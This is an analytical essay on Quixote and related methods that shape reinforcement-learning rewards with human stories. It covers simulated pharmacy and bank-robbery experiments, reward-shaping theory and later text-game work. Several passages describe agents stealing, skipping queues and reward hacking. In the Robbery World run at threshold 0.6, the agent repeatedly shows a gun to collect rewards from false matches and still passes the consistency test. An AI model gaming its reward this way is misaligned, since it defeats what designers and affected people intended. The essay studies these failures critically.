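           s ← s′
           n ← n′
       Lower ε slightly.

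OUTPUT: the policy that takes, in state s at node n,
        the action a with the highest Q(s, n, a)
```

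## What the reward makes an agent do, on and off the script

Under Quixote's reward, a robot pays for the medicine only if the honest trip scores higher than theft. Without discounting, as in Pharmacy World, a trip's total is the sum of its story rewards minus one point for every off-script action. The honest trip therefore wins when

(story rewards of honest trip − story rewards of theft) > (off-script actions of honest trip − off-script actions of theft).

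The extra story reward must exceed the reward lost by taking the extra steps. The extra story reward depends on the stories and the base reward the designer picked, while the loss depends mostly on the map.

### When honesty pays

In an invented town, the base reward is 10 and the graph allows a single plot, so every event has a weight of 1. The robot completes eight events: it leaves the house, goes to the doctor, gets a prescription, goes to the bank, withdraws money, goes to the pharmacy, buys the medicine and goes home. A thief leaves the house, walks straight to the pharmacy, takes the medicine and walks back. He earns a story reward only for leaving the house, because the tree puts the doctor and the bank before the pharmacy.

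| Town | Trip | Events | Off-script actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Honest | 8 | 60 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Original | Theft | 1 | 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Distances doubled | Honest | 8 | 120 | 80 − 120 = −40 |
| Distances doubled | Theft | 1 | 40 | 10 − 40 = −30 |

The robot behaves honestly in the original town but steals in the larger one, although the stories and the story rewards are the same in both. The honest trip always earns 70 more points than stealing before steps are counted, but it takes 40 extra steps in the original town and 80 in the larger one. Each step subtracts one point, so the two trips would score the same in a town 1.75 times the original size.

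A designer could stop the agent from stealing in the larger town by raising the base reward above 80/7, or about 11.4. But the designer would need to know the distances or find a value by trial and error, as Harrison and Riedl did. The weights matter too. If the seven extra events had an average weight of 0.5, they would be worth 35 points, and stealing would earn more reward even in the original town.

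The robot can also combine parts of the two trips. At each node it compares what it would earn by following the rest of the script with what it would earn by finishing the quickest way. Rewards it has already collected don't affect the comparison. Suppose the doctor lives so close to home that visiting him adds only 6 steps to the theft in the larger town. The robot's best plan is then to visit the doctor, get a prescription and steal the medicine anyway. It earns 30 − 46, or −16, which is more than it earns from either trip in the table. So checking that an agent starts on the script doesn't show that it will stay on it.

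Discounting makes long detours much harder to justify. In Robbery World γ is 0.9 and no story reward exceeds 2, so even an endless run of story rewards would be worth at most 20 when it began. Let V be the value of the honest route from its first story reward onwards, and suppose the agent has to take k more off-script actions to reach that reward than a thief needs for the whole theft. If the thief earns no story rewards, honesty wins only when

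V > 10 (1/0.9ᵏ − 1).

For k = 10 the right side is 18.7, and for k = 11 it is 21.9, which is more than V can be, so no plot, however long, could draw the agent more than ten extra steps out of its way. Multiplying the base reward by 100 would only raise this limit to 50 steps. The limit hardly matters in Robbery World, where characters are either inside or outside the bank and never walk far, but a robot on an errand across town would reach it almost immediately.

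### Waiting in line

The same arithmetic determines whether a robot waits its turn. In the toy pharmacy, queueing is optional and earns 5 points. Suppose the robot completes that event when it reaches the front of the line, and loses a point for each moment it waits before then. Handing over the prescription, paying and leaving earn the same 25 points whether or not it queues, so it joins the line only if it would lose fewer than 5 points by waiting. It queues if the wait is three moments, but if the wait is ten, it walks past everyone to the counter. This also counts as normal behaviour because the graph contains plots without a queue. The robot therefore pushes in when the line is long, which is when pushing in wrongs the most people.

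If every plot included the queue, the robot would stay in it much longer. The reward for queueing would rise to 10, and the robot would have to finish queueing before it could earn anything for the three events that follow. Queueing would then be worth 10 + 10 + 5 + 10, or 35 points, minus the points lost by waiting.

A robot that skipped this compulsory queue could still go to the counter, hand over the prescription, pay and leave, but those three actions would now cost a point each. Taking the medicine and leaving would cost only two, so the robot has no reason to pay once it has jumped the queue. Queuing and paying scores 35 minus the wait, while stealing scores −2, so the robot waits for up to 36 points' worth of time and steals the medicine if the line is longer. The tree makes later steps of the script conditional on earlier ones, which strengthens the incentive to be polite but also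 means that one lapse removes every later incentive.

The robot's behavior also depends on how the simulation defines each action. If joining the line were enough to complete the queue event, the robot could collect the reward and then walk to the front. A storyteller who writes that John stood in line means that he stayed there until his turn, but the reward covers this only if the programmer builds it into the action.

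### A reward that changes the best policy

Researchers often give a learning agent extra rewards along the way so that it finds a good policy sooner. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

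Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any measure of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its ordinary reward. The theorem is that every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa. The proof is short. The extra reward lowers the best attainable Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: an extra reward of any other form can change the best policy unless one knows something more about the environment. With a potential, the cyclist gains points by riding towards the goal but loses them again by riding away.

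There is a catch when training consists of separate runs, or episodes, that can end in different ways. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only two terms remain:

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

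The first state's potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the last state's potential depends on how the episode ends. In Grześ's example, one ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The shaping reward makes the second ending look better for any γ above 10/99. Setting the last state's potential to zero fixes this, because the final step then takes away whatever the agent has gained from shaping along the way.

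Quixote's reward for Pharmacy World fits this scheme, except that the robot keeps the extra points at the end instead of giving them back. Compared with a plain reward that subtracts one point for every action, including story events, Quixote adds 11 points for each story event: 10 as the story reward and 1 to cancel the deduction. If the potential of a state is 11 times the number of events the robot has completed, then with γ = 1 the extra reward is exactly Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

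| Original town | Plain reward | Quixote's bonus | Total under Quixote | Total with repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trip | −68 | +88 | 20 | −68 |
| Theft | −21 | +11 | −10 | −21 |

If the bonus points are taken back at the end, the theorem applies and theft remains the best policy, as it was under the plain reward. If the robot keeps the points, honesty is the better policy because an honest robot gets home with 77 more of them than a thief. Quixote works because it leaves out this final deduction, an omission that Grześ treats as an error.

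Strictly speaking, Quixote redesigns the reward, because it changes what counts as a successful errand. The designer would get the same totals by giving the whole bonus when the robot got home, 11 points for each event in the right order. Compared with that reward, rewarding each event as it happens is reward shaping in the strict sense, since it leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it easier to learn by giving feedback earlier.

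Klassen describes a very similar experiment by Ng and colleagues, in which the potential only speeds up learning. An agent on a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. As in Quixote, its state includes its progress so far, and its potential rises with each flag. But collecting the flags is part of the task even without the potential. In Pharmacy World, the robot can bring home the medicine without going near the bank or the doctor, so those stops matter only because of the story reward.

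The Robbery World version departs further from the theorem. With γ = 0.9, a potential-based reward would subtract a tenth of the node's potential at every step the agent stays at the same node. Quixote doesn't do this, so its bonus doesn't have the required form even before the episode ends.

### The same penalty for theft and first aid

Quixote penalizes theft by a single point, the same penalty a robot receives for walking towards the counter. Theft is unattractive only because the thief misses the rewards for following the story. Georgia Tech said that Quixote's signal "reinforces certain behaviors and punishes other behaviors", and The Christian Science Monitor reported that the system is punished for each bad decision, but the penalty is not specific to bad decisions.

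The reward penalizes every off-script action equally, so only the number of them matters. Suppose a customer collapses in the toy pharmacy while the robot is waiting. Calling for help takes one action and loses the robot a point, as does taking the medicine or pushing another customer aside. Helping earns nothing now or later, so the robot is better off ignoring the customer unless he is in its way. It won't normally steal either, because stealing would forfeit the rewards for the rest of the script, even though the act itself is penalized no more than calling for help.

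Even on ordinary errands, the story rewards keep the robot only to the main plot events, and most of what it does lies between them. There, it is still the kind of agent described on Science Friday, one that offends people by optimising too hard. It will squeeze between a parent and a child if that saves a step on its way to the counter.

Riedl suggested on the programme that a more informative penalty might come from stories. He said that villains tend to get what they deserve, so a system should in theory be able to learn that certain behaviours end badly. Quixote cannot learn this way, because it would treat a thief's arrest as another event that earns points.

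Wu and Lin (2017), of National Taiwan University, treat off-script behaviour differently in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They also want to prevent a robot from robbing a pharmacy to get a drug or passing an injured person to save time. They keep the designer's task reward but adjust it by comparing the agent with records of what people do in the same state, whatever those people's goals were. The agent receives a penalty if it is more likely than people to take an action they almost never take, and a bonus if it is less likely than people to take an action they nearly always take. Both the penalty and the bonus grow with the difference between the agent's behaviour and people's. In all other cases, the agent receives only the task reward.

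Wu and Lin tried this in a simulated room of 10 by 10 squares. A robot had to fetch milk from the opposite corner, and 16 babies were in the room, five of them crying. Walking onto a baby's square comforted a crying baby and hurt a quiet one, but the task reward depended only on the milk and the number of steps. There were 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot had plenty of room to treat the babies well without taking extra steps. With the adjusted reward, it learned to avoid more of the quiet babies and comfort more of the crying ones. It helped more babies than the simulated people whose behaviour it had learned from, because it could plan a route that reached several crying babies.

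The experiment shows that an agent can learn to distinguish harmful detours from helpful ones without a list of rules. It didn't test whether real human records would teach the right distinctions, because Wu and Lin generated their human data with a program that followed the two rules about babies 95 percent of the time. The method also gives little guidance in rare emergencies. If a state never appears in the records, their formula treats people as equally likely to take any action there. With suitable thresholds, the robot then gets neither a bonus nor a penalty and goes back to saving time.

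### When the next event can't happen

A Quixote agent handles small disturbances well. If someone moves the robot away from the counter, its place in the tree stays the same and it can still head for the next event. Harrison and Riedl hoped to use this in interactive games, where a person might control one of the characters. They expected the learned policy to contain enough information for the agent to respond to anything the player did.

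That seems too optimistic for actions that make the next event impossible. Suppose the robot in the invented town arrives with its prescription and money and finds the pharmacy closed. The two remaining events, buying the medicine and going home, are worth 20 points together. If the pharmacy opens soon, waiting is worthwhile. If the robot would lose much more than 20 points by waiting and can break in, it does better to break in. A person would probably go home and explain, but returning without the medicine earns no story reward and doesn't complete the errand.

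A small change in procedure can cause trouble even when the pharmacy is open. If the toy pharmacy starts requiring customers to pay before they hand over the prescription, the payment comes too early to count, so the robot loses a point and its place in the tree doesn't change. Handing over the prescription then earns 10 points as usual, and the next event in the tree is payment. If the pharmacist accepts money twice, the robot pays again, because a second payment earns 5 points and makes leaving worth another 10. If he doesn't, the robot can't earn those 15 points and has no further guidance. A compulsory queue causes the same problem in an empty pharmacy, because the robot has no line to join and can't complete the event. Stealing then scores better than paying.

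All these examples assume that the robot met the new situation during training and learned the best response to it. A robot that first meets a closed door after training has no learned Q-values for that situation, so its choice may be arbitrary. Harrison and Riedl intended to train an agent once per environment, but new opening hours make the pharmacy a slightly different environment.

Harrison and Riedl foresaw one way the script could fail. A medical examination in Pharmacy World sometimes fails, which could leave the agent without a prescription and with no way to finish except stealing. So they added a weaker drug that the agent can always buy without a prescription. This is a sensible fix, and it also shows how much the agent's good behaviour depends on the world around it, since someone has to make sure that an honest way to finish always exists.

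Stories could supply some of these alternatives. Riedl told Science Friday that the pharmacy agent is told about different things that might happen on the way. If enough storytellers described a closed pharmacy and a trip to another one, the graph could include both. But fewer people will think to mention rarer events, and Scheherazade discards events that too few people describe.

### Freedom to deviate

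Harrison and Riedl regard some departures from the script as an advantage. They write that the reward guides the agent but lets it deviate "in extreme situations", or when it can reach its goal more efficiently. In a passage of the ethics paper quoted in R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways*, they similarly write that an AI that has absorbed a culture's values will strive to avoid psychotic-appearing behaviour "except under the most extreme circumstances". Riedl writes in his position paper that such agents will avoid harming or inconveniencing people "whenever possible".

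An agent clearly should have some freedom to leave its script. The Christian Science Monitor pointed out that human heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking all the rules, and a robot waiting in line should leave if the building is on fire. But Quixote's agent deviates only when the time it saves outweighs the story rewards it gives up. A situation therefore counts as extreme if the honest route is very long or can't be completed. A customer collapsing doesn't count, because helping him saves no time, so the robot would keep to the script despite the moral reason to leave it.

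Suppose the robot in the invented town already has enough cash to skip the bank. It should go straight from the doctor to the pharmacy and pay, but no base reward makes it do this. Skipping the bank takes the robot off the script and forfeits the five remaining story rewards. With a base reward of 10, that loses 50 points, so the robot makes the pointless trip. If the designer lowers the base until the trip isn't worthwhile, the robot skips the bank, but then paying earns nothing. Stealing forfeits the same rewards and takes fewer actions, so the robot has no reason to pay.

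This makes the freedom to deviate more of a loophole than a safeguard. In a small simulation, a designer can close it by setting the story rewards high enough to outweigh any possible detour. The agent will then follow the script whenever the script can be completed, even if that means some useless trips to the bank. That is acceptable for an errand, and much better than theft. Raising the rewards gives no protection when the next event is impossible, because a reward the agent can't reach has no effect on what it does.

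Riedl also defends the method as modest in scope. He told Science Friday that the agent was not a general intelligence and had "one specific task". The Monitor likewise reported that Quixote works best on jobs very similar to those in its stories. A narrow task does help, since a designer can go through the ways a pharmacy visit might fail and provide for the likely ones, as Harrison and Riedl did with the weaker drug. In a video game, where the designer controls every door and a mistake harms nobody, that may be enough. But in Georgia Tech's statement, Riedl recommended the method for robots that "need to interact with humans" to do their jobs. Even if a robot has only one errand, any of the people it meets may fall ill, change the procedure or close early.

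## The two simulations: a pharmacy and a bank robbery

Pharmacy World and Robbery World, the two simulations that Harrison and Riedl published in 2016, test whether an agent trained on Quixote's reward follows one of the permitted plots from beginning to end. This is a more basic test than sending a robot among people who fall ill or close early. The pharmacy agent followed a permitted plot whatever the results of its medical examinations. The robbery agent also did so at every setting, but at one setting it carried out a very strange robbery that still passed the experimenters' test.

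### The errand in Pharmacy World

Pharmacy World is a grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The bank holds money, and the pharmacy stocks a weak drug and a strong one. The agent needs only money to buy the weak drug, but it also needs a prescription to buy the strong one. It can get a prescription only by having an examination at the doctor's office or the clinic, and each examination fails with a probability of 0.25. The agent can also take the drugs or the money without dealing with the pharmacist or the teller. The errand ends when the agent gets home with either drug, though Harrison and Riedl describe the strong one as preferable.

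The pharmacy simulation uses a plot graph drawn by hand. Its 13 events are leaving the house, going to the bank, withdrawing money, going to the clinic, getting or not getting a prescription there, the same three events for the doctor's office, going to the pharmacy, buying the strong drug or the weak one, and going home. The graph allows 213 plots, probably so many because it leaves much of the order open. For example, if nothing fixes the order of the trips to the bank and the clinic, then going to the bank, withdrawing money, going to the clinic and getting a prescription can interleave in six ways. In one of them, the agent goes to the bank, leaves for the clinic and only later withdraws the money. A precedence relation can't rule this out, because it requires one event to come before another but not immediately before. The agent still has a reason to avoid such plots, because it loses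 a point for every extra step.

After 200,000 training episodes with the 827-node trajectory tree, the experimenters inspected the agent's learned policy. Only the examinations involve chance, so the errand can go three ways. The frequencies below follow from the failure rate if the two examinations are independent.

| Examinations | The agent's route | How often |
|---|---|---|
| First succeeds | Clinic, bank, pharmacy (strong drug), home | 0.75 |
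| First fails, second succeeds | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy (strong drug), home | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 |
| Both fail | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy (weak drug), home | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 |

The agent therefore brings home the strong drug on 15 of 16 errands and never steals. All three routes are plots in the graph.

The agent earns a story reward for failing to get a prescription, just as it does for succeeding, because both are plot events. After a failure, it also earns rewards for going to the doctor's office and for the result of the second examination. The first route completes eight events, and each of the others completes ten. If the rewards for the two additional events outweigh the extra walking, an errand with a failed examination can score higher than one that goes smoothly. This did no harm here because the agent could not influence the doctor, but an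 agent that could fail an examination on purpose might have had a reason to.

### How hard the pharmacy test was

Once the agent reaches a counter, acting honestly takes only about one more action than stealing. The agent requests the money before withdrawing it, and requests the drug before buying it. The extra action earns a story reward and preserves the agent's chance of earning later ones.

The third route is a less demanding test than it seems. The agent has no prescription and could get the strong drug only by stealing it, but the reward, as Harrison and Riedl describe it, includes no bonus for bringing that drug home. Buying the weak drug completes a plot event and leads to another reward for going home, while stealing the strong one loses the agent a point and leads to no further reward, so the agent had little incentive to steal.

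Stealing is most tempting at the start, when the agent could skip the clinic and the bank and walk straight to the pharmacy. Whether it does so depends on the distances, which the experimenters don't give, but their result sets a rough limit on them. The honest trip completes seven more events than a theft if the first examination succeeds and nine more if it fails, which averages 7.5. Each event earns at most 10 points, so the extra events are worth at most 75 points on average. If the learned policy was the best one, the honest trip therefore took on average fewer than 75 more off-script actions than a theft would have. The true limit is lower, because some of the events appear in only a fraction of the plots and earn less than 10 points.

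Within that limit, nobody can tell how close the agent came to robbing the pharmacy. The experimenters chose the base reward of 10 because it produced acceptable policies, so the experiment shows that a suitable value existed for this map but not how much further apart the buildings could have been.

Harrison and Riedl expected an agent rewarded only for fetching the strong drug to steal it, but they report no training run with that reward. In a comment reproduced in the forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl says only that such an AI "might steal the drug". The expectation is reasonable, but training such an agent for comparison would have shown how many actions theft saves on this map, and therefore how strong the incentive to steal was. Without that run, their conclusion that they had prevented "psychotic behaviors" is somewhat stronger than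 their evidence.

The reported results also come from a single learned policy, and a second training run might have produced a different one. The learning rate was 0.5, so the most recent examination makes up half of the agent's estimate of what an examination is worth, and the one before that makes up a quarter. A few unlucky visits to the clinic late in training could make the agent go to the doctor's office first, if the two are about equally far away. This would be harmless, but the same bad luck could also change a close decision about whether to get a prescription at all.

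No storyteller took part in Pharmacy World, and the experimenters matched the events to the simulation themselves. The graph's "hospital", for example, is a clinic in the simulation, which is obvious to a person but which a program would have to work out from the words. The experiment therefore tests only the later part of Quixote, which turns a correct plot graph, already matched correctly to the simulation, into an agent's behaviour.

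It doesn't test manners either. None of the 13 events is waiting in line, and the description of the world mentions no other customers. Georgia Tech's announcement that a robot "would be rewarded for waiting patiently in line" described what the method should do. The ethics workshop paper seems to use the same errand. In the World Economic Forum's account of that paper, the robot learns to take the time to go to the bank and withdraw money for the drugs, and its description of the test doesn't mention a line.

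### A bank with three characters

Robbery World starts from 60 stories about a bank robbery that crowd workers had written for Scheherazade. Scheherazade turns them into about 350,000 plots, most of which differ from others only slightly in the order of events.

The simulated world has two locations, inside the bank and outside it. John, the robber, starts outside, and Sally, the teller, starts inside. The police are absent until they arrive outside the bank. The objects are a cash register, a bag, a note, a gun, a revolver and some money. Characters can move, pass objects to one another, pull out a weapon, show it or shoot someone with it. They can also open the register and put money into it or into the bag. Sally can press an alarm or call the police, and the police can make an arrest. There are 97 distinct actions, and only one can happen at a time.

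A run in Robbery World ends when John leaves the bank with the money, in his hands or in the bag, or when he is dead or under arrest. Some stories continue past that point. In a sample story that Harrison and Riedl print, John leaves with the money, and the next five sentences describe how Sally calls the police, the police catch him and a court convicts him. Because the run ends when he leaves, an agent can earn the reward for his arrest only by following a plot in which the police reach him before then. The listed actions don't include a conviction.

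### Two robberies without stories

This time the experimenters trained comparison agents. The first earned a reward for ending the scenario in any way. It had the police arrive immediately and arrest John before he had taken anything. The second earned a reward only if John left the bank with the money. John walked in, opened the register, took the money and walked out without dealing with anyone.

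Both agents found a short way to the reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward on the second action is worth 90% of its full value at the start, while one on the fourth is worth about 73%. The first agent therefore got a higher discounted reward by having John arrested than by letting him finish the robbery.

Harrison and Riedl count both policies as inconsistent with the stories. The first reaches the end without the events that should lead up to it. The second leaves out Sally and the police, although John deals with at least one of them in every story.

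These outcomes are failures because the aim was a believable robbery, though by ordinary standards they aren't so bad. Nobody gets hurt in either, and in the first the bank keeps its money, although John's arrest is arguably unfair. Of the two experiments, only this one used real stories, and it rewarded the agent for robbing a bank in the usual way.

The comparison also favors Quixote. Neither of the simple rewards depends on how the robbery happens, so there was little reason to expect a convincing robbery from them. A programmer who wanted John to confront Sally could add a reward for her handing over the money, and perhaps another for calling the police. The two runs show that rewarding only the goal isn't enough to produce a convincing robbery, but they don't measure how much better a set of stories is than a few extra handwritten rewards.

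### From perfect matching to word vectors

Harrison and Riedl then trained an agent with Quixote's reward, matching actions to plot events by hand. The agent's policy completed a plot from the training set. They treat this run as the best that Quixote could do in Robbery World and the runs without stories as the worst.

Next they used Quixote's automatic matching, which compares word vectors, and trained an agent at each of three similarity thresholds. All the agents had 500,000 training episodes.

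| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | What happened | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without police | Yes |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same as with perfect matching | Yes |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John showed Sally his gun repeatedly | Yes |

Even the lowest threshold leaves fewer than 1 percent of the original plots, because plots that differed only in unmatched events become identical. The researchers consider this reduction promising for larger problems, but a smaller tree also gives the agent less of the story to follow.

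In the 0.8 run, none of the police's actions was similar enough to the sentences about the police, so Quixote removed those events from the plots. The agent then had no reason to bring in the police, and it never did. John presumably gets away, whereas in the sample story he is convicted of robbery.

In the 0.7 run, the automatic matching missed two events that the experimenters had matched by hand: Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving. The agent learned to include both even though they earned no story reward, presumably because Sally can't hand over money that is still in the register and the police can't arrest John before they get there. This is the best evidence in either experiment that reinforcement learning can restore missing steps of a story.

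But it can restore them only when a later reward depends on them. At 0.8, no event involving the police was left, so no later reward depended on their arrival.

### Why John keeps showing his gun

At a threshold of 0.6, many different plot events match the action in which John shows Sally the gun. Harrison and Riedl give the example of "John sees Sally". No action in Robbery World really corresponds to this event, but Quixote matches it to any action whose similarity is above the threshold.

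A made-up example shows how such a match can arise. Suppose the action's label is "John shows Sally gun", and each word is a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. "John sees Sally" shares two of its three words with the four-word label, so the cosine between the sentences is 2/√(3 × 4), or about 0.58. Real word vectors are not all at right angles, and "sees" and "shows" probably point in somewhat similar directions. If their cosine is 0.3, the cosine between the sentences rises to 2.3/√12, or about 0.66, which is enough for a match at a threshold of 0.6 but not 0.7.

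Most of this similarity comes from the characters' names. The rule against pronouns filled the stories with "John" and "Sally", which may well have made false matches more likely when Quixote compared the same sentences with actions involving both characters.

The trajectory tree still prevents the agent from earning two rewards for the same event, but in this run one action can complete several events in a row. Each time John shows the gun, the agent moves to a new node, where showing the gun may earn another reward.

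Discounting makes this especially attractive. Suppose showing the gun has a similarity of 0.65 to each of the next five events, so that it earns 1.3 points each time. Five repetitions are then worth

1.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) ≈ 5.3.

Now suppose the agent could complete five events with more suitable actions, each worth 1.6 points, but had to prepare for each with an off-script action that loses 1 point. All five pairs of actions together are worth only about 1.5 points at the start. A false match that is always available can therefore beat five true matches that each need preparation.

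More training wouldn't have fixed this. The experimenters found that 500,000 episodes were enough for learning to converge at every threshold, and they present the sequence with the repeated gun-showing as optimal. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The efficient thief has the same kind of problem, but here the reward came from stories.

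### A test that every story-trained agent passed

Harrison and Riedl call a policy consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot used for training. The gun-showing policy meets this definition. Each time John shows the gun, Quixote matches the action to another plot event, and the matched events form a plot in the training set. One of these events may be John seeing Sally, even though he actually showed her a gun. The consistency test relies on these matches, so it can't detect a false one.

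The standard also changes with the threshold, because the test uses only the plots that remain after unmatched events are removed. A robbery without police passes at a threshold of 0.8 because the police are missing from all three remaining plots. In an extreme case, John entering the bank could be the only event left, and an agent that had him enter would be consistent with its training set regardless of what he did next.

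The experimenters judged the comparison agents by a stricter standard. They assumed perfect matching between actions and events when they ruled that the immediate arrest was inconsistent. They did not apply this standard to the story-trained agents, although they could have scored every policy with the matches they had already made by hand. Showing a gun would then no longer have counted as seeing Sally, and the missing police would have counted against the 0.8 policy unless the full set included a plot without police.

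The test still has some use because an agent fails it by leaving the plot halfway, like a robot that gets a prescription and then steals the medicine. A consistent policy therefore shows that the story rewards were large enough to keep the agent on its plot to the end. This supports the paper's fairly modest conclusion that Quixote biases learning towards the plots in its training set.

It can't help anyone choose a threshold, because all three passed. The experimenters noticed the problem at 0.6 by reading the sequence of actions, and they acknowledge that most people would probably find the behaviour unnatural. Someone who can't program could do the same in a world this small, but it would be much harder with a policy that responds to a player's choices, because there would be many sequences to read.

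### One policy for the robber, the teller and the police

Simulation is a good way to find mistakes of this kind because John can show Sally his gun thousands of times without frightening a real person, and the designer can then raise the threshold and start again. The experimenters could also change the matching while keeping the stories and the world the same, so it is fairly clear that the matching caused the strange behaviour.

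But Robbery World is a poor guide to how an agent would behave among other people, because a single policy controls all three characters. Sally has no aims of her own. If she gives John the money, it is because doing so advances the plot or sets up an action that will. The policy can also bring in the police or keep them away, depending on which suits the plot.

The pharmacy agent controls only itself, but the people it deals with have little independence. Apart from the failed examinations, Harrison and Riedl describe nothing that can go wrong. The teller hands over the money and the pharmacist sells the drug. The paper mentions no guard or alarm, so a thief would apparently have nothing to fear. This makes the agent's honesty a little more informative, since fear of getting caught can't explain it. But the simulation also contains none of the harm that makes theft wrong.

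Both experiments ended by testing the agent in the world where it had trained. The experimenters didn't move the bank or close the pharmacy after training, so the results can't show whether an agent would stay honest in a town it hadn't seen.

Harrison and Riedl left the interactive version of Robbery World to future work. They report no trial with a human player, and only the experimenters judged whether the robberies looked natural.

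## Later experiments in text games, judged by people

Seven years after the Robbery World experiment, Riedl's group asked people outside the laboratory to judge agents trained on stories. Peng and colleagues presented Story Shaping in October 2023 at the same conference series that had published the earlier paper. Like Quixote, Story Shaping rewards an agent for how it carries out a task, but almost all of its components are different. The experiments use text games, in which a player reads a description of a room and types a command such as "go east". Each run produces a transcript that a judge can read without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

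### One story and a list of facts

Story Shaping starts from a single story. For the game *9:05*, in which a man wakes up and has to go to work, the story is one sentence about having a Pop-Tart and a shower first. A program that identifies who does what in a sentence converts the story into a knowledge graph, a set of facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object. For example, it turns "I drink coffee in the kitchen" into (you, drink, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). The relations for actions come from VerbAtlas, a catalogue that groups verbs by meaning.

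While it plays, the agent builds a second graph that describes the game. A language model reads each new description and answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?", and the answers become facts in the graph. Actions leave facts too, so an agent that drinks coffee adds (you, drink, coffee). If a new fact is identical to one in the story's graph, the agent earns a bonus. The full reward at each step is

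r′ = r + α rˢ + β rᵉ, with rˢ = n × ρ.

The first term, r, is the game's own reward, which in these experiments comes from winning. The story bonus rˢ is a fixed amount ρ for each of the n new facts that match the story. Only facts that are new in the current run count, so a second cup of coffee earns no further story bonus. The exploration bonus rᵉ rewards the agent for learning things about the game that it has never recorded before, which makes it more likely to find what the story mentions. The designer sets α and β to scale the two bonuses.

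Peng and colleagues point out that Quixote needed dozens of stories, while their method, Story Shaping, needs one. One is enough because the method doesn't try to find out what is typical. Scheherazade counted how often people mentioned an event, while Story Shaping relies on a single writer's story, so if that story is eccentric, the agent's behavior will be too.

The story's graph also doesn't put events in order, unlike Quixote's trajectory tree, in which each event becomes available only after the ones before it. Peng and colleagues left the order out on purpose because some events can happen in any sequence, and the agent will discover by trial and error which ones can't. Events that are impossible in the game never earn their bonus, so they don't have to be deleted before training, as they did in Quixote.

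Suppose the toy pharmacy is a text game that gives 5 points for getting home with the medicine. The story says that a customer stood in line, handed over a prescription and paid, and each of these facts earns a bonus of b. Let γ be 0.9, the value Peng and colleagues used, and ignore the exploration bonus. If every action takes one step, the robot has three sensible routes:

| Route | Actions | Discounted total |
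|---|---|---|
| Steal | enter, take medicine, go home | 4.05 |
| Pay but skip the line | enter, hand over prescription, pay, go home | 3.65 + 1.71b |
| Queue and pay | enter, queue, hand over prescription, pay, go home | 3.28 + 2.44b |

The robot steals if b is below about 0.24, pays but skips the line if b is between 0.24 and 0.5, and does everything properly if b is higher. This improves on Quixote in one respect, because each bonus is separate and one lapse leaves the others in place. A Quixote robot that skipped a compulsory line had no reason left to pay. The designer still has to find a large enough bonus, and the game's own reward still gives the robot a reason to get the medicine by any means. If the pharmacy is closed, breaking in, taking the medicine and going home is worth about 4 points.

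If the bonuses don't depend on order, the robot earns the same three by going straight to the counter, paying, and joining the line afterwards. If the line takes several moments, this is the better plan, because two of the bonuses arrive sooner. The agent learns by trial and error that it can't pay before it has entered the shop, but nothing in the game stops it from being served out of turn. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews agents that learn norms, observes that methods based on modified rewards implicitly assume agents will "pursue compliance in good faith", which a robot that queues after being served does not do.

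### Showers, coupons and a doctor

To test the method on everyday behaviour, Peng and colleagues trained an existing game-playing agent, Q\*BERT, with and without a story in three games, and ran each version 20 times per game. In *9:05*, the player can leave for work immediately or get ready first. In *Shopping*, the aim is to buy clothes at a mall, and the story mentions getting a coupon and trying the clothes on. In *See Doctor*, the player has to get some medicine, and the story's narrator, who has a cold, drinks hot water, takes a shower, and then goes to the hospital for a prescription.

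| | *9:05* | *Shopping* | *See Doctor* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs won, with story / without | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 95% / 95% |
| Average steps, with story / without | 16.30 / 7.25 | 12.35 / 6.30 | 19.15 / 14.30 |
| Average "commonsense" score, with story / without | 3.90 / 0.40 | 3.70 / 0.90 | 6.70 / 0.70 |
| Highest possible score | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Judges who saw more common sense with story / without / tie | 64% / 9% / 27% | 67% / 8% / 25% | 54% / 23% / 23% |

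The agents trained on stories won just as often but took longer. Winning *9:05* is worth 5 points. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a win on the 7th step is worth about 2.7 at the start, and a win on the 16th only about 1.0. The bonuses for breakfast and a shower were evidently large enough to make up the difference.

The commonsense score is much weaker evidence of common sense than it looks, because it is essentially the bonus the agent was trained to collect. Peng and colleagues define it as the total intrinsic reward earned in a test run. In the test games, the agent earns two points for each of a few chosen events taken straight from the story: the Pop-Tart and the shower in *9:05*, the coupon and the fitting in *Shopping*. The man in *9:05* can also change his clothes before work, but this earns no points because it wasn't in the story. A score of 3.90 out of 4 shows that the agent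 learned to do what its story described, but the judges' ratings are needed to tell whether those actions were sensible.

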